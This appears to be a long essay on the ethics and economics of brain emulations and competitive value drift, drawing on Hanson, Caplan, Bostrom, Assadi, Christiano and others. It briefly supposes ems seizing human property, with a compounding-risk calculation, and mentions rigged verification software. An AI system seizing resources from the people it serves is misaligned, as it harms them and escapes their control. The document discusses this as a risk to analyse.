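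In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues that the best evidence about ems is the most productive people alive today, and that none he knows are "remotely 'robot-like'". He searched for research on what makes workers productive and found nothing to suggest that docile or tortured workers do best in modern jobs. This is good evidence about ordinary workers, but no employer has yet been able to alter a worker's mind and copy the result. One of Hanson's readers points out that a company would gladly switch to an em that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power. Many such changes could add up to a very different mind.

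Hanson limits his claim to the early em era, whereas Alexander describes where the spectrum leads. Both could be right if devoted workers give way to altered ones as engineers learn more. The answer may also vary by job. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson says threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour. If the same holds for alteration, a firm might strip down the em who checks page numbers but not the one who negotiates with clients.

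The job may go to neither kind of lawyer. Hanson assumed that other forms of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. But AI systems already do a great deal of skilled work, and a human emulation may still be decades away. If those systems are unconscious, the case in the third column of the table is now the most likely.

### What the altered worker's life is worth

Even if Alexander and Hanson agreed that competition would produce altered workers, they would still disagree about whether that mattered. Alexander groups the altered worker with the unconscious system. He isn't sure what it would mean for her to be conscious, since she does nothing interesting with her consciousness, and he says that with some effort one could dismiss a stably wireheaded economy as morally neutral. Hanson sees her as a more extreme version of the devoted worker, and accuses Alexander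 of finding value only in people's leisure hours.

Alexander's grouping is hard to accept. If someone turned her reward switch the other way and left her in pain all day, nobody would call her pain neutral just because her thoughts were dull. So her contentment should count for something too, unless only suffering matters.

Hanson's argument from admiration has a different problem. People admire a surgeon who works eighty hours a week largely because she cares about her patients, and they admire Alexander because he is curious about so many things. The altered lawyer cares about the contract but not about whether the client gets the house. Our admiration for workaholics is a reason to value devoted workers, but that reason doesn't obviously apply to a mind without the concerns that make devotion admirable.

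### Caplan and who counts as a descendant

Writing at Econlib, Caplan objects to Hanson's framing. He says that he and almost everyone else would regard the biological humans as their descendants, yet Hanson writes very little about them in the book. Hanson replies that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, and that he writes about ems as people because any other wording would be unreadable.

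In a second post at Econlib (2016), Caplan calls the scenario very bright for biological humans, who would own most of the wealth and become immensely rich. He expects ems to have hard or even hellish lives if they are conscious, but he doubts that they would be. On his blog, Bet On It, he predicts that most ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He calls this a great outcome if ems aren't conscious, because they would feel nothing.

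If Caplan is right about consciousness, no em is conscious, whatever it says about its feelings. Only biological humans could then accept or reject the change.

But Caplan's conclusion is risky. If there were a trillion ems and a 1 per cent chance that they were conscious, the expected number of conscious slaves would be ten billion, more than the number of people alive today. Sympathy may not protect them. In Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan predicts that people would treat ems worse than other mammals and more like characters in a video game. Hanson answers in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain. So unless someone killed them against their will, the first people scanned would have to expect decent treatment.

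If ems are conscious, it matters much less whether they are anyone's descendants, because strangers' suffering counts too and nobody may enslave people for being unrelated to them. A copy of the lawyer remembers her childhood and shares her sense of humour, as no grandchild could, but isn't biologically related to her. Hanson expects copies of about a thousand people to make up most of the workforce, so to nearly everyone else most ems would be copies of strangers. In *Fuller on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he says biological humans probably won't see ems as basically the same as themselves. That weakens his comparison with a parent whose children reject the family's values, since parents owe their own children a patience that they may not owe to strangers.

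Both populations would also be alive at the same time. The foragers were long dead when farmers came to admire kings, but Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two of human time. The lawyers who lost their wages and the copies who replaced them could both say whether they accepted the change.

Their interests may conflict. Caplan calculates that if each em generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, a human year containing a hundred generations would bring a risk of

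1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

He thinks human-like ems would be dangerous in this way and robot-like ems would be safe. If he is right, the traits that make the devoted worker's life worth more than the altered worker's also make her a greater threat to her neighbours.

### Whether numbers can make up for lost variety

In an exchange posted at Econlib (2016), Caplan asked Hanson to rate some possible futures out of ten. Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out, 5 to one that reaches the em stage, and 4.9 to one in which biological humans go extinct a year after that. Caplan replied that this extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. Hanson answered that a tenth of a point is a huge harm when the whole future is worth so much. This is true, but by his scores, reaching the em stage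 is still far better than never developing AI, even if biological humans go extinct.

Caplan can disagree without an unusual theory of population if ems are unconscious, because even an infinite number of them would have no value. If ems are conscious, he would have to say that no number of other minds could compensate for the loss of ours.

Suppose ems are conscious and we must choose between two worlds. One has ten billion varied people, each with a welfare of 50. The other has a trillion ems, each with a welfare of 2. These ems are copies of a thousand originals, with a billion copies of each.

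| Assumption | Varied people | Copied ems | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare adds up across lives | 500 billion | 2 trillion | Copied ems |
| Average welfare is what matters | 50 | 2 | Varied people |
| All copies of one person count as a single life | 500 billion | 2,000 | Varied people |
| Copies add less and less, up to a million per original | about 500 billion | about 1 billion | Varied people |
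| Copies add less and less, up to a billion per original | about 500 billion | about 667 billion | Copied ems |

Adding up everyone's welfare favours the ems, but it also implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of excellent ones.

Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether running the same conscious life N times is worth N times as much as running it once, or about the same. He points out that scanning one brain and copying it would probably cost less than scanning many, so anyone who values copies as much as different lives has a reason to make a uniform population. Kent's copies live identical lives in sealed computers, whereas two copies of the lawyer start to differ as soon as they open different files. Counting the lawyer's copies as one life would be strange, especially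 if one of them was in pain.

The last two rows use a simple version of an idea in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which MacAskill developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. If the copies of one original have a total welfare of w, they contribute

wC/(w + C)

This grows almost as fast as w at first but never reaches C, the limit for one kind of mind. The limit barely affects varied people, because each person is a separate kind.

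The paper explains why most theories of population give no weight to variety. Suppose a thousand very different people have good lives, and one of them is slightly better off than the rest. Raising everyone to her level is an improvement. Replacing them all with copies of her then leaves every welfare score the same, so under a theory based only on those scores, the thousand copies are better than the original thousand people. MacAskill thinks this is a mistake, and argues that few people offered a very long life would spend it repeating the single best experience. Yudkowsky's warning about a mind without boredom draws on the same intuition. A critic, in *The Reified Referent*, suggests that variety may be valuable only as a means, such as by helping people explore.

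Forethought's version counts experiences instead of people, and near-duplicate experiences lose much of their value only when there are very many of them. The experiences of a billion devoted lawyers with different friends and jokes might lose fairly little value, but those of a billion altered lawyers absorbed in the same clause would lose far more.

### The verdict

By the standard of what people today would approve after reflection, an economy of devoted workers is acceptable if the originals agreed to be copied, the copies are glad to be alive, and everyone who loses a wage has something else to live on. People would still lose leisure, and someone who cares about average welfare or variety may reasonably think the loss too great. Replacing devoted workers with altered ones would be a loss even if every altered worker were content, because they would lose friendship, curiosity and most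 other concerns and gain only freedom from wanting them. A world of altered workers is still better than one with nobody in it, as long as they don't suffer. Unconscious systems are welcome as tools, but it would be a disaster if they replaced conscious beings entirely.

How dangerous this is depends on facts about ems that nobody has established yet. If minds that rest, wander and enjoy themselves do better work, employers will have a reason to keep the lawyer as she is. Hanson says that productive people are happier, but his evidence comes from people whose employers could not adjust their happiness and output separately. Alexander points out that researchers could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of one em. A firm could soon find out whether the altered lawyer drafts more contracts, perhaps before anyone else had decided whether to allow the alteration.

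## Leaving descendants free or steering their values

Even if everyone agreed that replacing devoted workers with altered ones would be a loss, they would still have to decide whether to forbid it, since a ban could do more harm than good. It might fail because firms moved their computers to a country without one. It might succeed but leave people much poorer, or the body that enforced it might use its power for something worse.

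People who want to steer their descendants' values would have to ask what entitles them to decide, because their descendants have no say. Much depends on the method. A council that closes all workshops at dusk changes what pays in the town but leaves the weavers free to feel as they like about their evenings. If it put a drug in the well that made everyone love singing, it would change the weavers themselves. The liberal case against steering is strongest against the drug, but Hanson thinks milder-sounding plans could also require alarming amounts of power.

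### Hanson's warnings about control

In 2012 Hanson replied to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wanted to slow AI progress until engineers could give AI systems stable and desirable goals. His reply, which a reader later reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, treats their worry as a conflict between generations. Human capacities have grown faster and faster, and values have changed faster whenever capacities did. People therefore increasingly share the world with younger, more powerful people who want different things. Hanson thinks it matters little whether those descendants are machines.

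Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Hanson uses the term "value totalitarians" for central powers that would try to prevent unwanted value change by controlling everything related to values. This could work with AI only if some of the first efficient systems had goals that engineers could read and set. Every team would also have to choose good values, or the first successful team would have to choose them and stop all the others. Hanson doubts that this is feasible and fears the concentration of power it would require, but he admits that it is worth considering as a response.

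The reader who reposted the reply objects that anyone who builds an AI makes choices that determine its goals. If building a friendly system counts as brainwashing, so does building an unfriendly one, and picking the easier design doesn't leave the system any freer. This is a good answer for minds that don't exist yet. According to the page, though, Hanson's criticism would make sense against heavy-handed control of ems. An em starts with a particular person's values, so changing them by force overrides what somebody already wants.

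Hanson made a related objection in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021). Some philosophers, including Toby Ord and MacAskill, had proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Humanity would then spend centuries, or perhaps a million years, working out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps such as redesigning human biology or settling space.

Hanson answers that irreversible change is ordinary. For example, families buy cars and shops move to the edge of town, and forty years later going back would cost a fortune, although nobody made a momentous decision. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war, and he thinks whoever had that control would be a world government. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it right. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus,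 a small group might be able to prolong it forever.

Suppose a period of reflection ends only when every group votes to end it. If a hundred groups vote once a year, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree in a given year is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so the reflection would last about 38,000 years on average. With ten groups, it would last about three years.

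Ord wants less control than this suggests. In a passage Hanson quotes, he guesses that the bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough for security, and he worries that a single world state could become totalitarian or lock in bad values. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. According to *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics object that becoming secure would require irreversible decisions about matters such as global governance before the reflection that was supposed to settle them.

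*The Long (Self-)Correction* also argues for delay, on the grounds that humans are not ready to build extremely powerful technologies. They lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. But an institution that could withhold such technologies from everyone would also be very powerful, and people with the same flaws would run it. The same problem applies to Hanson's later proposal to steer culture towards adaptation, since a government able to do that would have much of the power he warned about in 2012.

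### Lewis's conditioners and Carlsmith's reply

The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, and of earlier generations over later ones. If one generation could give its descendants whatever values it chose, it would dominate everyone who came after. The descendants might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have determined how they would use them. Even within that dominant generation, a few hundred planners, whom Lewis called conditioners, might choose for billions.

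Teachers have always shaped their pupils, but Lewis thought they passed on a morality they believed applied to themselves too, as grown birds teach young ones to fly. The conditioners would be more like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Because the conditioners would decide what kind of conscience people have, their own consciences could not guide the decision, and Lewis expected them to act on impulse instead. He concluded that only a belief in objective values can keep rule from being tyranny.

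Carlsmith takes the worry seriously because AI might give people alive today this kind of power. Even a worldwide democratic decision would include only a tiny share of the people it affected. And if objective values exist, conditioners who didn't believe in them might lose something precious without noticing. But he thinks Lewis counts too many things as tyranny. If there are no objective values, a father who teaches his son to share is also imposing a preference. The father can't avoid this by consulting the boy's values, because a small child doesn't have settled ones yet.

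Carlsmith also distinguishes creating a person from altering one. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips, and you push it towards another button that creates Bob, who loves joy. You have not broken into Alice's house and changed her brain. You have not enslaved Bob either, because he acts on his own reasons just as he would if nobody had planned him. If you learned today that someone had created you because your values suited their aims, you would be as free to quit your job as you were yesterday.

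This answers the charge of slavery, but part of Lewis's worry survives. If one planner creates a billion people like Bob, they may all be free, but they will all share any mistake in the planner's choice, and there may be nobody left who would recognise it. Carlsmith does not think the distinction justifies every attempt to shape the values of AI systems, but it is useful for ems. A firm that copies the lawyer who most enjoys drafting is choosing who will exist. If it instead removes her other desires against her will, it does to her what the intruder would have done to Alice.

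### Competition does not ask descendants either

Descendants don't get to choose their own values even if people decline to steer them. A child in the late-working weavers' town never chose to find free evenings dull. The families who might have taught her to enjoy them had lost their customers and left before she was born.

In an em economy, employers themselves may do what Lewis feared. A firm that alters a lawyer to make her more profitable is a poultry-keeper in his sense, and a law against this would protect her from conditioning. Because many firms would make these choices instead of one planner, some might leave their workers unaltered, but only for as long as they could afford to.

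In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi examines what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Jared Diamond called it the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

An evolutionary future need not be bad. The term also doesn't cover every future with competition, since people may set up markets and elections for a purpose. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody still counts as a chosen future.

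Assadi thinks competition may turn out to be stronger than recent history suggests. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which probably costs them money, yet they haven't been conquered or driven to copy less restrictive countries. Like Hanson, he suspects the wealth that allows such choices may not last. He adds that technology has changed too quickly for any one set of practices to take over, so selection may have more effect if invention slows down. People might later gain the power to choose their future, but by then competition could have changed what they would choose.

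### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers how people could keep competition from eliminating eudaemonic agents, starting with preventing their rivals from arising. Ems could check every copy against its original, and error-correcting codes could make accidental changes extremely rare. But new kinds of agent would still appear as people learned, improved their minds or combined modules in new ways. Stopping this might require a static society that banned experiments, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself. And some people alive today would gladly give up leisure and copy themselves many times, and he sees no ethical way to remove them from the population. He therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems hostile to human values.

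Bostrom's other remedy is to change what competition rewards by taxing the outsourcing of parts of one's mind and subsidising eudaemonic minds. People would then outsource only where it brought the greatest returns. He prefers this to a ban because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to do a job.

Suppose eudaemonic agents and their rivals start with equal wealth, which grows each period by 1 per cent for the eudaemonic agents and 2 per cent for the rivals. If the government taxes away a quarter of the rivals' gains and gives the money to the eudaemonic agents, both groups' wealth grows by 1.5 per cent and their shares stay equal, without the government dictating what anyone has to want.

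Someone who trusts free markets might ask why this needs a government at all, since people who care about eudaemonic lives can spend their own money on them. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt:

- **Theft.** Powerful rivals might take the eudaemonic agents' property by force, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour them.
- **Changing values.** Some eudaemonic agents may lose their values or have offspring who don't share them, and unless at least as many agents change in the other direction, their numbers will shrink.
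- **Free riding.** A million people may all want eudaemonic life to continue, but each knows that her own contribution makes almost no difference, so they all spend their money on something else.

Taxes can help with free riding, but one country can't solve the problem alone. A neighbour that contains only the rivals and doesn't tax them will keep growing by 2 per cent a period, doubling in size relative to the taxing country every 141 periods. The taxing country has stopped selection among its own citizens but still faces selection between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run.

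A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that includes its own enforcement. Bostrom thinks it could leave most of life alone and permit experiments, because it could intervene if one went wrong. But he concedes that creating a singleton might allow an oppressive regime to become global and permanent, and he leaves open whether anyone should be promoting one now.

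### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi thinks three conditions could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and strong defensive advantage.

In multilateral coordination, several powers restrain themselves without a common ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, risked overfishing their waters. They limited the number of licences, divided the area into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved on by one place every day, and the fishers watched each other. Rival states would find this harder, because they hide information and can't easily commit to keeping a promise. They could deposit large sums they would lose if they cheated, or build machines together to enforce their agreements.

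However, the builders might cheat too. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software meant to confirm that an object was a real warhead under an imaginary disarmament treaty. The winner's program looked harmless but would approve objects containing very little nuclear material, so a country could have pretended to dismantle weapons it kept.

A group with a strong defensive advantage can ignore its competitors because they can't take what it has. Foragers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because, for a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distance might one day protect space settlements in the same way, but nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence.

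If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these conditions, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no government) × P(no coordination | no government) × P(no defence | neither)

where "government" means a world government, the vertical line means "given", and the whole calculation assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI. Someone who puts each of the three factors at 70 per cent has to accept at least a 34 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. To get this minimum down to 1 per cent, she would have to put each factor at about 22 per cent.

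These figures don't measure the chance of a disaster, because an evolutionary future might be good. The starting assumption is also questionable, since competition could happen to produce a future people would have chosen anyway. Assadi aims only to show that ruling out an evolutionary future takes a lot of confidence about things nobody knows.

Assadi is cautious about trying to prevent a future shaped by competition. If competition shapes history more than deliberate decisions do, we should doubt that our own decisions can stop it. He also quotes Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world government would have no outside world to compare it with and could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi suggests that multilateral coordination may be a more promising goal than world government.

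### Separating values from competition

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a way for people to keep competing without letting competition determine their values. Two rivals could agree to stop competing while they work out what they want, but they would have to pause economic growth as well as war. Instead, each could have AI systems compete on their behalf by earning money and providing protection. The rivals would meanwhile think, talk and change at their own pace, and later tell the systems how to use the resources gained.

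This depends on AI systems that reliably serve their owners, and on having something to delegate. An em who earns just enough to pay for her hardware could not afford a representative. Christiano admits that the separation would be incomplete, because people learn from talking to others but can also be manipulated by them. If the rivals deliberate slowly, one may become far more powerful before they agree on how to treat each other. They would do better to agree while neither knows who will win. Christiano also worries that without competition, people might put vast resources into projects that nobody really likes.

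Values might also survive competition without any such arrangement. Agents who care about something besides winning could behave exactly like their rivals while the competition lasted, then pursue what they cared about once they were safe. For example, a household might weave every night until it owned the whole town, and from then on close at dusk. Assadi credits the researcher Carl Shulman with an early version of this argument, from 2012.

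But the household may no longer want its evenings by then. It also has to make sure each new generation shares its purpose, while a rival who doesn't mind what his heirs value doesn't have to. If 1 per cent of households lose the purpose in each generation and none regain it, only about 37 per cent will still have it after a hundred generations. The plan also requires the competition to end, and without a strong defensive advantage or an enforceable peace, it may never be safe to stop competing.

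A protected niche requires less patience. Bostrom objects only to rivals that would reduce the total room eudaemonic agents have to live in, so he sees no need to reshape the whole economy. A country could set aside some towns where workshops close early, and tax imported cloth to keep those workshops in business. The townspeople would have to remain free to leave. The niche would preserve only part of what people value, but everyone else could see how the alternative works.

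### Goldstein and Salib's case for markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib argued in August 2026 that existing liberal institutions (markets and democratic government) are the best way to manage even the far future. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in early industry and predicted a crisis. Wages rose instead, partly because democracies built welfare states in ways nobody could have planned.

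Their case for markets is that people's choices among goods at different prices reveal what they want, including wants they couldn't have put into words. A central planner might process information very well and still lack this knowledge. Their case for democracy is partly about rulers' incentives. A ruler who depends on a hundred generals can buy each of them a palace, but one who depends on fifty million voters gets more support by building roads. Voters can also correct a bad policy without knowing the best one, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and vote the government out.

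Goldstein and Salib think lock-in is less likely than many writers suppose. They point out that a leading analysis assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which has never existed. Elections, separated powers and individual rights are meant to prevent one, but they restrain a government much better at home than abroad. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 to about 15 per cent. A similar acceleration could take a country that already has 15 per cent to about 95 per cent, however democratic it was.

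Goldstein and Salib also argue that some proposals for improving the long-run future sound liberal but could become illiberal in practice. One is MacAskill's "viatopia", a society in a good position to steer itself towards a nearly ideal future. He formally defines it as having an expected value at least half that of the best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group could seize power with a 20 per cent chance of reaching 50 per cent of the best feasible value, and would otherwise achieve nothing, while a liberal society would be certain to reach 45 per cent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 per cent, but only the coup could produce a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are not sure that MacAskill would recommend it, and his definition doesn't imply that people should ignore the odds, so their example works better as a warning against aiming at a threshold than as a criticism of him.

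Their objection to the long reflection is more serious. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years, so people could spend that time preparing for radical change only if someone stopped growth first. If an AI did the reflecting in an hour, people would either have to obey its conclusions or be free to ignore them.

Goldstein and Salib's own defence has a gap when values themselves change. They mostly measure welfare by the satisfaction of preferences, and a market serves whatever preferences people have, so an economy of altered lawyers could satisfy its members perfectly. They acknowledge that locked-in values would be more worrying if a good life also required things such as friendship or art.

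The best objection to this view, raised by its own proponents, is that copying voters could undermine democracy. Democracy works partly because raising new voters is expensive and they don't reliably vote as their parents want. If every brain emulation or AI system had a vote, a firm could copy its most loyal employee until it had a majority, so whoever bought the most computing power would win the election.

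They suggest several remedies. The law could deny a vote to systems that merely act for a human owner, since these would duplicate the owner's vote. It could also limit copying, or cap AI systems' combined share of the vote. If there were a hundred ems for every human and the ems' share were capped at a third, each em's vote would count for 1/200 of a human's. That would be hard to defend to a conscious em who remembers voting as a human. They also suggest requiring random variation in the political views of new minds, or installing basic liberal values in them. This would deliberately steer values, and someone would have to decide which values counted as basic.

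It seems that liberals can't entirely avoid steering their descendants' values once people can manufacture voters. They can still prefer rules that limit everyone's power to shape new minds over rules that let a government design those minds.

### Lock-in, uncontrolled change and keeping both reversible

Values have never stayed fixed for very long, partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi explains how AI could change this. Systems that don't age could run a government, store its aims with error-correcting codes and reset any copy that drifted. This would protect the government's aims from competition, whether they were good or bad.

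Suppose competition would certainly destroy 30 per cent of the future's potential value, and a permanent world tyranny would destroy 90 per cent. A plan to create a world government might prevent the first loss, produce the tyranny or make no difference. The plan is worth trying only if it is more than twice as likely to prevent the loss as to produce the tyranny. If there is only an even chance that competition would destroy that 30 per cent, the plan must be more than five times as likely to succeed as to end in tyranny. Doubts about whether a change would be harmful are therefore a good reason to avoid drastic remedies.

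They are not always a reason to wait. In the weavers' town, people have generations to notice a loss and change the rules. An em population might change within weeks, and once the unaltered lawyers are gone, nobody may want to bring them back. People uncertain about both dangers should prefer actions that they could later undo and that keep the change from becoming permanent.

| Action | What people could still reverse | How it could fail |
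|---|---|---|
| Store unaltered copies of ems and guarantee them the means to run again | The loss of a kind of mind | Owners stop paying for storage, or nobody restarts the copies |
| Protect communities that live differently, and let members leave | The loss of a way of life elsewhere | Outsiders stop caring and withdraw the protection |
| Tax or restrict harmful practices under laws that expire unless renewed | A mistaken policy | The law expires after the people who valued it have gone |
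| Make narrow treaties among several powers, with inspections | A dangerous race, without creating a world ruler | Someone cheats, or one power outgrows the rest |

Bostrom suggests something similar for individuals, which he calls a safety pact. Before altering her own mind, a person would give people she trusts the power to reverse the change if it turned out to be one she would not have approved beforehand. An em (an emulated human mind) could appoint a copy of herself to reverse it within a set time. The altered person might object to being changed back, so the pact would have to settle in advance whose wishes count.

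A power to control everyone's values should lapse unless many independent groups agree to renew it, so that a small group can't keep it going by vetoing its repeal. But the law should also forbid a firm from making a change it couldn't undo until the firm shows that the people affected understand the change and can refuse it without losing their living. A council unsure about free evenings could close half the town's workshops at dusk for ten years, support the weavers who lost money, let everyone move between the two halves, and then vote again.
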